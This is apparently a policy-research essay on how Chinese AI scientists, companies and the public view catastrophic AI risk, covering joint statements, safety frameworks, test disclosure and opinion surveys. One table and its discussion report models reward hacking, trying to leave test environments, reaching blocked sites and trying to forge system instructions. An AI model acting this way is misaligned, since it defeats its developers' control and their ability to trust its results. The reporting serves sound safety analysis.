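| Extinction statement, May 2023 | making the risk a global priority | at least 4: Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Zhan Xianyuan, Zhang Jianyi | none known |
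| Call for red lines, September 2025 | an international agreement by the end of 2026 | at least 4: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Xue | none known, but Zhipu signed as a company |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | a ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | at least 2: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | 1: Zhang Peng of Zhipu |

These are minimum counts. The Center for AI Safety lists fifty names at the top of its extinction statement, and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* claims more than 300 prominent supporters but displays fewer. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) did not yet include Zhang Jianyi, who teaches at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. The extinction statement was also signed by the president of the China business of HTC, which makes phones and headsets, not frontier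 models.

The last two statements complicate the usual contrast between company leaders. Zhipu endorsed the call for red lines as an organisation. No American frontier developer is among the organisations displayed, though OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security signed as individuals.

A month later, Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, signed the statement against superintelligence. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) found that six Anthropic employees, four from OpenAI and five from Google DeepMind had signed, but none of the three companies' leaders had. Nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba's cloud business signed. Asia Business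 Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed.

Taken literally, the text Zhang Peng signed goes further than anything his colleague Tang Jie has said in his own words. But signing a text that someone else wrote takes less commitment than giving a speech, and Tang's letter of July 2026 shows that Zhipu did not change course.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

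The same scientists have met Western colleagues at five conferences, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yao, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, convened the first in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, organises the series. Most participants are computer scientists, but governance scholars and some former officials also attend, including Fu Ying, once China's vice-minister of foreign affairs. Each meeting has ended with a joint statement.

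The first statement, signed near Oxford, warned of a serious risk that future AI systems "may escape human control altogether" and said that AI might pose an existential risk, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Its signatories asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also wanted governments to define lines that no AI system may cross, and to be able to shut down every copy of a system that crossed one.

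In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed what those red lines should be. They said nobody should develop AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Zhang Peng signed this statement too. Zhipu's planned self-training system could cross the line on autonomous improvement, depending on how much of the process people still direct.

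The Venice statement of September 2024 called AI safety a global public good, which every country benefits from and none can secure alone. The signatories, who included Tang Jie, proposed international agreements for emergencies and more research on verification, so that governments could check one another's claims. They also wanted developers to show their own authorities that a model would not cross the red lines, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

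By July 2025, when the group met in Shanghai, its members were describing present systems as well as future ones. They wrote that some AI systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They called for rigorous testing before and after release, red lines that other countries could verify, and AI designed to be safe from the start.

The latest meeting, in London in 2026, focused on misuse. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories expected people with minimal technical skill to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They thought biological misuse would soon follow, and saw the cyber threat as a warning of later dangers, including loss of control.

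Besides Zhang Peng and Tang, a few people from Chinese companies have signed these statements. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, as a signatory in Beijing, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the model developer StepFun, as a signatory in Shanghai. The lists for the first four dialogues include nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba or Tencent. They also do not include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, though one Anthropic researcher signed twice.

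After two of the meetings, in Beijing and Shanghai, participants presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials and company executives. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, describes the officials in Beijing as enthusiastic. That would fit the distrust explanation, since Yao helps lead the group and it sells nothing. But the account comes from the hosts, and the officials may only have been being polite.

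### What a collection of quotations can measure

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, compared what experts in the two countries had said. For China, they began by searching for the usual Chinese term for AGI (*tongyong rengong zhineng*, 通用人工智能), then used the results to find more keywords, such as "existential risk" (*shengcun fengxian*, 生存风险) and "alignment" (*duiqi*, 对齐). For the United States, they focused on policymakers and statements to government bodies, such as testimony to Congress.

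In both countries, they prioritized senior academics, officials, people likely to advise officials, and experts at frontier companies. They chose statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security, and did not try to describe the debate about how likely those risks are.

Experts in both China and the US have expressed concern about AGI, about AI escaping human control and about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes itself more capable. A paper from Peking University's computer science department described the default result of such an explosion as inevitably catastrophic. Yoshua Bengio told the US Senate in 2023 that loss of control could come within a few years. The main difference was that Chinese texts also covered political speech. Under one 2024 Chinese standard, providers were to be cautious about models that can deceive people or copy themselves,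 and to suspend users who repeatedly tried to generate "illegal, unhealthy" content.

This method can show that some senior people hold a view, but not how common that view is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 Chinese experts feared extreme risks and 900 thought the idea absurd, while in the United States the proportions were reversed. A search for statements acknowledging the risk would find plenty of quotations in both countries, and the two lists might look much the same. To compare the countries properly, a researcher would have to choose the speakers first and then record what all of them said, including those who dismissed the danger or never mentioned it.

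The keywords make the problem worse, because people who write about "alignment" or "existential risk" are more likely to take the subject seriously. Wasil and Durgin acknowledge that their selection was subjective and not comprehensive, and they describe the Chinese scholars who raise existential risk as an "influential minority". MIRI's collection has the same limitation, because its compilers were looking for encouraging signs. Any list of outspoken scientists has it too, because people like Yao and Zeng are famous abroad partly for their warnings.

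The study contains a little evidence about founders. Although Wasil and Durgin looked for experts at frontier companies, they quote Amodei on existential risk but no head of a Chinese company.

### The sceptics

Many senior Chinese scientists have different complaints about AI. Mei Hong of Peking University, a former president of the China Computer Federation, has argued that enthusiasts take isolated successes out of context and promise too much. Zhu Song-Chun, who directs a state-backed programme to develop AGI, calls the field exciting on the surface but chaotic in substance, and thinks the attention paid to large models has pushed fundamental research aside. Sun Weimin, the chief engineer of the CAC, said in 2025 that large models were still a long way from being real tools of production. Daniel Fu collects these remarks in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (2025) and describes such scepticism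 as the prevailing view. But the survey he cites for this dates from March 2023, before China had released its first chatbot, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

Someone who thinks large models are mostly hype has an honest reason not to warn about them. But people who doubt today's methods don't always dismiss the risks. Zhu objects to the current methods but not to the goal of AGI, and Zhang Bo considers present systems dangerous because they are so unreliable. Scepticism also can't explain why Liang Wenfeng has said little about risk, since he expects AGI in his lifetime.

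Western scientists also disagree about extinction, as Yao and Mei seem to in China. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the extinction statement, as The Decoder noted at the time. In October 2026 Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists called for an international body to set containment standards for AI that can carry out cyberattacks. LeCun did not join them, and he attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures and not to an existential risk, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

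### Why scientists can say more than founders

A professor can call AI dangerous without frightening investors or prompting a regulator to inspect a product. Professors mostly speak to students, colleagues and ministries, while a founder's remarks also reach shareholders and customers. But many American founders have the same commercial worries, and a few warn about AI risk anyway. Where someone works therefore explains the difference between Chinese scientists and founders better than the difference between Chinese and American founders.

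Advising the government is also part of a senior Chinese academic's job. According to Singer and colleagues, academics are often the main way policy ideas reach the party's leaders. When Xue warns about loss of control, he is doing an adviser's job, and officials can accept the warning without seeing it as criticism. A founder who gave the same warning would be raising doubts about his own company's product, and perhaps about a national priority.

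Academics face political constraints too. University presidents are generally party officials, and Logogram writes that shrewd people avoid contradicting the party's guidelines. But scholars have considerable room to comment when the leadership has not settled its view, and it had not settled one on extreme AI risk in 2023 and 2024. Logogram suspects that some scholars also want to be seen among the world's farsighted technologists. It doubts that their warnings are propaganda for foreigners, since most of those it cites were made in Chinese to Chinese audiences and never promoted in English.

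Meeting foreign colleagues can also be risky. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, a deputy director at Tsinghua CISS, argues that Chinese and American experts need places to talk without political, regulatory or reputational consequences for themselves or their companies, and without worrying about future travel. Xiao's request suggests that such worries are not rare. A founder who joins a dialogue puts a whole company at risk, while a professor mostly risks a visa and some standing at home.

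The scientists' warnings also weaken the cultural explanation, because the scientists lived through the same rapid modernisation as the founders and still reached gloomy conclusions. Some had spent years abroad, though. Zhou worked for IBM in the United States for over a decade, and Zhang Bo spent two years at the University of Illinois. This may have brought some of them closer to Western ways of thinking about AI.

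### An institution of their own

Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023, and several Chinese scientists wanted China to have one too. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists responded warmly when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then appeared to compete to become that institute. That September, Zeng showed the United Nations a slide naming a Chinese research network as the rough equivalent of a safety institute.

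The China AI Safety and Development Association debuted at the Paris summit in February 2025. It brings together existing bodies, including Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a state research academy, so the government did not have to choose among them. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and its leading figures include Yao, Xue and Zeng. In Paris, its members presented a document calling for scientists and governments to set early warning thresholds for AI that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans".

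The association gives these scientists a recognised way to speak for China abroad and more weight when they advise officials at home. It has little power of its own. Singer and colleagues found that it had no separate staff, research teams or budget in 2025, while the British institute had more than 100 employees and £50 million a year. The association doesn't test Chinese models itself, although some of its members do. Singer and colleagues believe that the scientists are genuinely concerned, but that the government backed them mainly to take part in international discussions. The association's name also differs by audience, with safety before development in English and after it in Chinese.

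Fu Ying, who announced the association in Paris, also defended China's open models there. Bengio had warned that releasing powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. Fu conceded that open models might be easier to misuse, but argued for openness on much the same grounds as Tang Jie later did.

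## What companies publish and what insiders report

If Chinese founders worry about frontier AI more than they admit in speeches, some of that worry should show up in what their companies promise, test and publish, or in what they tell colleagues and investors in private. Zhipu, whose leaders have signed several of the scientists' statements, was the only Chinese company among the sixteen that made safety promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

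Chinese companies do a fair amount of safety work that their founders seldom talk about publicly. But most of it deals with content rules or engineering faults, and people in the industry report that catastrophe rarely comes up in private either.

### Promises in Seoul and at home

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Mistral signed safety commitments alongside Zhipu at the Seoul summit, according to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if a model has them.

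The number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Zhipu missed the deadline for publishing one. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, citing the Future of Life Institute's index, reported that Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud business still had no public framework in December 2025. Zhipu had indicated that it was working on a plan for existential risk.

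Signing the Seoul commitments is therefore weak evidence of what a company will do or what its leader believes. Mistral signed them, though its CEO, Arthur Mensch, calls extreme risks science fiction.

Many more Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge on AI *anquan* in December 2024. The AI Industry Alliance of China coordinated it, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) by SCSP, a US think tank that studies technological competition. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the pledge used language similar to that of the Seoul commitments. In both, companies promised to attack their own models in search of severe threats (red-teaming) and to be more open about their most capable systems.

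DeepSeek and the others may have stayed away from Seoul because the process was Western-led, not because they objected to the promises. But a Chinese company can't easily refuse an industry alliance that works closely with a state research institute. The pledge shows that seventeen companies were willing to sign safety language their industry body had approved, but we can infer little from it about whether any founder is seriously worried about AI risk.

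The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, not a commercial developer, wrote the first comprehensive Chinese framework for severe AI risks, together with the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. The framework sets "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous abilities.

### How often Chinese developers publish test results

Two organisations have counted the safety results that Chinese developers publish, and their figures look very different. In its July 2026 annual report on AI safety in China, Concordia AI found that five of ten leading developers had published safety evaluation results alongside at least one release in the previous year, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. The American research firm SemiAnalysis found results for 31 of the 857 models, or 3.6 per cent, that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to the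 Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

Both figures can be right, because Concordia counted companies and SemiAnalysis counted releases. A developer passed Concordia's test if it published results once in the year. SemiAnalysis did not let a result for a main model cover its smaller or specialised versions, so a company that tested its flagship and then released a dozen variants would score badly. SemiAnalysis's count also goes back to 2021, before ChatGPT, and includes 116 research models alongside 741 meant for products, according to Arab48 (2026).

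SemiAnalysis counted only specific findings about a named model, such as how often it produced harmful output or how well it resisted attempts to get round its safeguards. It did not count general statements that a company had trained its model safely. Only nine of the 31 results were available at or before launch. If a result for an open-weight model is published later, people may already have copied the model.

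SemiAnalysis also found no frontier text model from a major Chinese developer with published tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. This finding is more informative than the 3.6 per cent figure because it concerns the dangers that Altman and Amodei talk about and doesn't depend on how many small variants a company releases.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some major launches, but nobody has applied the same test to all their releases since 2021. SemiAnalysis warned against using its percentages to rank companies by safety or concluding that a company had run no tests because it published no results.

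DeepSeek has published a document describing its safety evaluations, simulated attacks and internal systems for managing risk. SCSP cites a report that the company also tests its models for frontier risks but keeps the results private. DeepSeek apparently takes these risks seriously enough to test for them but chooses not to discuss them in public, and Liang Wenfeng never mentioned them to his investors.

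State-backed testers also limit what they publish. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, found high safety or security risks in some Chinese models, but ChinAI notes that it left most of the names out of its published results. This may be why companies agree to take part.

Chinese developers also spend a lot of time on tests that the government requires. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk, in *China's Mythos Moment*, that complying is burdensome and that nearly all the staff hours go to political and social content. The China Media Project examined one set of sample questions, which test whether a model answers that advocating human rights can threaten state power and that public artwork can be a form of terrorism. A large Chinese safety team can therefore have little time to work on loss of control.

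This may be changing. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and, in October, new curbs on the use of Moonshot's Kimi for cyberattacks. In May it had found that safeguards against misuse were improving across the models it monitors, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Developers seem to act sooner on a danger they can picture, such as a customer using their model to hack a bank.

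ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has reportedly set up a top-level department for AI data and safety. The work described in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) is mostly finding, cleaning and generating training data, so the department may do less safety work than its name suggests.

### What engineers admit in technical papers

Researchers at Chinese companies write quite openly about models that misbehave. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville searched Chinese developers' 2026 technical papers for problems like the one behind OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. He looked mainly for reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its developers wanted.

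| Company | What its researchers reported |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | a model reached the code site GitHub although other routes to it were closed, tried to forge system instructions and brought down internal systems |
| Zhipu, Xiaomi | agents used network access from their test environments to look for answers |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 sometimes crashed systems during early training |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 tried to leave its test environment to find answers |
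| MiniMax | reward hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbots, with nothing on escapes |

Alibaba's Qwen team goes further in one paper and calls reward hacking "an inevitable consequence" of training a model hard towards an imperfect goal. Western researchers who worry about loss of control make much the same argument, but the Qwen paper is about how to reward coding agents reliably. The team treats reward hacking as a training problem and doesn't say what it might mean for more powerful systems.

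None of the papers describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or damaging anyone else's systems. Colville doubts the public would hear about such an incident. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. The United States has no comprehensive federal requirement to disclose them publicly either, though OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published several accounts of their own incidents.

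Zhipu tried to be more open about one kind of danger by publishing a list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, which it described as already public. It later took the list down, and now says on its website that future findings will go through state databases. Colville takes this as a sign that such openness depends on the government. A company in this position may know a lot about what its models can do but have no easy way to tell the public.

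Research on frontier AI safety is growing quickly in China. Thorbecke cites Concordia AI figures showing that monthly output rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. In its 2024 report, Concordia AI counted papers with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and left out safety work on smaller models. A count like this includes papers from universities and state laboratories, so the growth may reflect the work of scientists there more than that of companies.

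### What executives and investors told the *Financial Times*

In mid-September 2026, executives and investors at leading Chinese AI groups told the *Financial Times* that there was no serious discussion of catastrophic or existential risk inside companies (Olcott, Leahy and colleagues, 2026).

An investor in two Chinese developers of language models hardly ever heard about AI safety in investor meetings. Researchers had recently begun to discuss it a little among themselves and socially, but nothing like the American debate had developed, because everyone was focused on making models more capable and solving urgent problems. This fits the transcript of Liang's meeting with his investors. Thorbecke reported in October that Anthropic, by contrast, warned investors of "existential" dangers in its share prospectus.

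An executive at a Chinese AI company explained the relative silence on risk by saying that DeepSeek and Moonshot want to build AGI but generally assume the Americans will get there first. The executive said that whichever company does so will have to answer the ethical questions, and that Chinese companies are meanwhile trying to close the gap and find business models that make money.

In the executive's view, these questions are someone else's to answer for now, which is slightly different from fearing that a warning would slow the company down. That position is comfortable for a company that is behind, but it will become harder to hold as the gap narrows. It also assumes that there will be time to answer the questions after somebody has built AGI, which Amodei and Bengio doubt.

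Someone familiar with Chinese regulators' thinking similarly told the newspaper that strict oversight would not serve the national interest at present, because China was still catching up. If officials do think this way, developers who speak about catastrophic risk have little reason to expect official approval, even if they wouldn't get into trouble.

### What companies told visitors to the Shanghai conference

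Two months earlier, fellows of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis had gathered similar impressions at the World AI Conference. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations with people, nearly all unnamed, in companies, research institutes and bodies close to the regulators.

Alvin Wang Graylin, who used to run the Chinese business of the phone maker HTC, found that developers generally treated safety as a matter of following government rules, which they already considered burdensome, and not as a research priority of their own. They gave loss of control little priority, though some safety institutes were paying it more attention. Contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information.

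Several people argued that American chip restrictions make Chinese AI less safe, because a company short of computing power will test less thoroughly. The argument has some merit, but a shortage of chips can't explain why a company would withhold the results of tests it has already run. The argument is also convenient for companies that want more chips. The request Graylin heard most often was for Washington to take Chinese firms off its sanctions, export-control and risk lists.

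He also found that Chinese developers tend to define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several. Someone who sees AGI this way will think of jobs and productivity before thinking of a machine that resists being switched off. Tang Jie's letter about superintelligence shows that not everyone in the industry does.

Graylin's colleague Paul Triolo was more impressed. He thought Chinese thinking about safety had changed a great deal since the previous year's conference, and he praised Zhou Bowen's laboratory in particular for treating safety as an engineering problem throughout a model's development. He also saw the beginnings of a national network for testing frontier models. The two accounts are mostly compatible, because much of Triolo's evidence comes from state-backed laboratories, universities and standards bodies, while Graylin was describing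 the priorities of commercial developers.

### Whether fear explains the private silence

The people who spoke to the *Financial Times* and to Graylin describe companies where AI catastrophe hardly comes up. If fear alone kept founders quiet in public, they should be franker in private, so fear is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The accounts fit better with a real difference in priorities, which may come from being behind Western companies, from pressure to make money, or from expecting dangerous AI to arrive later.

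The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from a few people, most of them unnamed, and the investor can report only what founders choose to tell investors. A founder might worry about AI risk privately, or discuss it only with two or three trusted colleagues who never speak to journalists.

The sources may also have been guarded. In September 2026 Beijing was dismissing American warnings as fearmongering, so telling a foreign newspaper that nobody in the company worried about extinction was the politically safe answer. Heads of Chinese laboratories also told Graylin they had felt no government pressure to stop releasing open models, yet Reuters and the *Financial Times* were reporting that officials had met major companies about restricting foreign access to the best ones. He thinks the laboratories may not have known about the plans, or that officials disagreed among themselves, or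 that the restriction was narrower than it sounded. Some of the people he met may also have known about the plans and preferred not to say.

Fear can also have less obvious effects. People who have spent their careers avoiding sensitive subjects may stop raising them even among friends, and after a while may hardly think about them. Private conversations would then sound as they do in these accounts. But this version of the theory is very hard to test, since it would count as supported whether or not people talked about these subjects in private.

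Liu Shengyu, who writes the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently at DeepSeek, has been unusually candid under his own name. On 13 September 2026 he published a personal blog post about living with AI more capable than people. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* translates parts of it. Liu expected AI to match his own work within a year. He saw no point in slowing down or sabotaging a model's training, because other companies would build the same thing and end his career anyway. He therefore felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

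Liu thought society might end up either as communism, with plenty for everyone, or with a few technology companies controlling most resources and a tiny minority having the best AI. He cut short his description of communism, saying he was worried about the censors. He then described the darker future in detail and attacked Anthropic. The post was still online five days later, and state-owned Yicai had covered it sympathetically.

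Liu was clearly thinking about censorship, but the passage he cut short was about communism, a politically sensitive subject for the party. He wrote at length about the dangers of AI. Like Chen Deli and Liang in their speeches, he wrote about unemployment and the concentration of power, and the passages ChinaTalk translates don't mention AI escaping control. Still, Liu works for a frontier developer and describes a race he can't leave, in terms many American researchers would recognise.

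### Brian Tse's case for agreement

Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, thinks people exaggerate the difference between the two countries. He wrote an article for *Time* titled "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S." He once advised OpenAI on how to release its early language models, and Concordia now helps leading Chinese laboratories write safety frameworks.

In his summary of *Chinese AI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Tse, host Nathan Labenz says Chinese safety researchers are working on the same problems as American ones, including biological weapons, loss of control and alignment, and are finding broadly similar solutions. The main difference is that the Chinese AI community talks less about when AGI will arrive or whether AI will suddenly start improving itself, and more about building useful applications.

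Tse also says that technologists and policymakers mix more in Chinese cities than their counterparts in Silicon Valley and Washington do, and so perhaps hold more coherent views on policy. He is describing the industry's culture, but this closeness could also explain why company leaders seldom say anything about risk that officials haven't already said.

His claim about experts has good support. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which sets out shared priorities for safety research, lists Tse, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou Bowen on its steering committee with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. People who took part in informal talks between Chinese and American think tanks in September told the *Financial Times* that both sides worried about very powerful systems escaping control. Some company employees also joined the talks.

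But the steering committee includes the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the big American developers founded, and nobody from a commercial Chinese developer. Tse is describing the people who work on safety, while the executives in the *Financial Times* were describing the companies that build most of the models. Researchers in different countries can agree about the risks even if their chief executives don't raise the subject.

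The China Media Project is sceptical of Concordia's account. It describes Concordia as a well-connected group that amplifies China's regulations, promises and discussions, and wants people to judge those by observable results. It also notes that open-source models, now a Chinese speciality, are hard to protect against misuse. Concordia's own reporting weakens the charge of flattery, since it found that half of the leading developers had published no safety results with any release in a year.

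## What surveys of the public, students and researchers show

Most people in China expect AI to do more good than harm, and since at least 2022 pollsters have found them far more positive about it than Americans. But few of those pollsters asked about loss of control or extinction, the dangers that Altman, Amodei and Musk talk about. The surveys are therefore a better guide to how people feel about chatbots and driverless taxis than to how they feel about those dangers.

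### How the public weighs benefits and risks

The widest comparison comes from Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, about 1,000 in each country. In China, 69 per cent said the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 35 per cent in the United States.

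The researchers asked people how benefits and risks compared "for you personally", and assigned each person one kind of AI at random: generative AI, AI that helps doctors, AI that helps managers hire people, or AI in general. Someone who welcomed better cancer scans but feared superintelligence could therefore still count as an optimist.

Most Chinese respondents (67 per cent) were at least moderately concerned about AI's risks, though this was the lowest share in any country surveyed. Job loss was their main worry or tied for first. On five-point scales, China scored 3.7 for expected benefits and the United States 3.1. For risks, China scored 3.1 and the United States 3.4. The two countries therefore differed more on benefits than on risks. Gillespie and colleagues did not include losing control of AI among the thirteen harms they listed.

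The study's summary for China, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), reports that only 10 per cent thought the risks outweighed the benefits. 63 per cent wanted AI regulation, and 69 per cent considered current safeguards sufficient.

More recent polls show a similar gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, taken in March and April 2025. Ipsos asked whether products and services using AI "have more benefits than drawbacks". More than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents agreed, compared with less than 45 per cent of Americans, according to Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*. In 2022 the figures were 78 and 35 per cent.

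In October 2025, the public relations firm Edelman surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries for its *Flash Poll* (2025). It asked how they felt about AI rather than whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. In China, 54 per cent embraced the growing use of AI and 10 per cent rejected it, while in the United States 17 per cent embraced it and 49 per cent rejected it. Results in Britain and Germany were similar to those in the United States.

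Edelman also found that 87 per cent of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent of Americans. So many Chinese people trust AI without embracing its spread. Some of that trust is not specific to AI, since people who say they trust most institutions will probably say they trust AI too. Edelman (2026) put average trust in business, government, media and non-governmental organisations at 80 per cent in China and 47 per cent in the United States.

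### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

The survey most relevant to founders and frontier risk is a small one by Corvino and Li (2024), published in *Survey*. In April 2024, they questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. They recruited through online forums that only current students can use and paid each person a few yuan.

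Eighty per cent of respondents agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, and 7.5 per cent disagreed. Seventeen per cent expressed concern that "machines with AI could eventually pose a threat to the human race", while 64 per cent did not. Thirty-five per cent favoured a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large-scale AI, and 43 per cent opposed it.

Corvino and Li took many of their questions from American polls, which allows some comparison.

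| Subject | Students in Beijing, April 2024 | US adults, earlier polls |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | 35% for, 43% against | 51–61% for, 19–25% against |
| AI as a threat to humanity | 17% worried | 44% called it very or somewhat likely |
| AI becoming smarter than people | 50% expected it | 67% thought it at least moderately likely |
| Worry about AI's effects on daily life | 49% had little or none | 72% had little or none |

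The last row shows that the Chinese students were less relaxed about AI in their daily lives than American adults were, contrary to the usual story. When the students ranked the risks of AI, surveillance and loss of privacy received the most first-choice votes, with 27 per cent. Existential risk received the second most, ahead of misinformation and inequality. But when Corvino and Li asked about the most likely causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. It also came last in an American poll that asked a nearly identical question.

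These answers are consistent with each other, because a student could believe that extinction is among the worst things AI could cause and still think nuclear weapons are more likely to cause it.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the two countries, because the American figures describe adults in general and the Chinese ones describe students at two elite universities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study from Harvard, cites two American polls that used the exact wording of the 2023 extinction statement. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 voters agreed with it, and in 2024 about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. The dates differ and the Harvard sample is small, but the gap of about 30 points suggests that elite students may be less alarmed than other people in their country, whatever the country.

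### How much the wording matters

The Center for Long-term AI in Beijing, run by the scientist Zeng Yi, asked Chinese respondents about the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. According to Corvino and Li, 27.4 per cent supported that pause, and 5.65 per cent supported a pause on all research into large models. But 90.8 per cent wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance covering every large model used in social services.

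Taken alone, the first figure suggests that the Chinese public doesn't care much about AI safety, and the last suggests that it does. A framework sounds responsible and, unlike a pause, doesn't require respondents to give anything up. If the two pause options were alternative answers to one question, they total 33 per cent, close to the 35 per cent among students a year later.

American answers shift just as easily with the question asked. Corvino and Li cite three polls on regulation from late 2022 and the first half of 2023. Support was 82 per cent for regulation in general, 70 per cent for federal regulation and 55 per cent for a federal agency that would oversee AI as the Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines. The 85 per cent of Chinese students who wanted their government to regulate AI had also answered a general question, so the fairest comparison is with the 82 per cent,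 which is nearly the same.

Question wording may even reverse a trend. Gillespie and colleagues found that the belief that AI's benefits outweigh its risks weakened between 2022 and 2024 in 15 of the 17 countries they had surveyed twice, including China and Germany. Ipsos found that the share of people who agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025, by 9 points in China and 12 in Germany. The different end dates may explain this, if opinion recovered in early 2025. But people could also have come to like AI products more while becoming less sure about AI in medicine and hiring.

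Corvino and Li asked students how worried they were about an extinction-level threat from AI, but described the results as agreement or disagreement that AI could pose one. This small change can matter because a person can think such a threat possible without worrying about it. The 64 per cent who were not worried may therefore include some who would agree that AI could pose an extinction-level threat.

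### What AI specialists expect

According to the first of the seven explanations, Chinese researchers expect dangerous AI to arrive later than American researchers do. The available surveys of specialists aren't comparable enough to show whether this is true.

The Center for Long-term AI asked Chinese students and scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI", a term that covers AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence. Of the respondents, 76 per cent thought people could achieve it, but most did not expect it before 2050. The results date from 2023 or earlier, before Chinese models came close to the American ones, so many respondents would probably give an earlier date now.

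Between August and October 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States who had written for or spoken at AI conferences. Stanford HAI reports that 73 per cent of them expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next twenty years, compared with 23 per cent of the American public. For the economy, the figures were 69 and 21 per cent.

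On these questions, American AI experts are closer to the Chinese public than to the American public. Yet some of the best-known American warnings about AI come from this optimistic profession. Altman and Amodei promise enormous benefits and warn of catastrophe, sometimes in the same essay. Optimism therefore doesn't by itself explain why Chinese founders leave out the warning.

A proper comparison would require asking people who publish at the same conferences the same question about catastrophe, with the same time horizon, and reporting the answers by country. It would also require enough Chinese respondents from both companies and universities.

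### Modernisation, everyday AI and culture

Afra Wang's story of her grandmother's clock suggests that people who have watched technology improve their lives will expect AI to do the same. Bai Guo, a business professor in Shanghai, gave *The New York Times* a more practical reason: AI already helps Chinese consumers choose a restaurant or avoid a hospital queue, mostly for free, while mass unemployment still feels remote.

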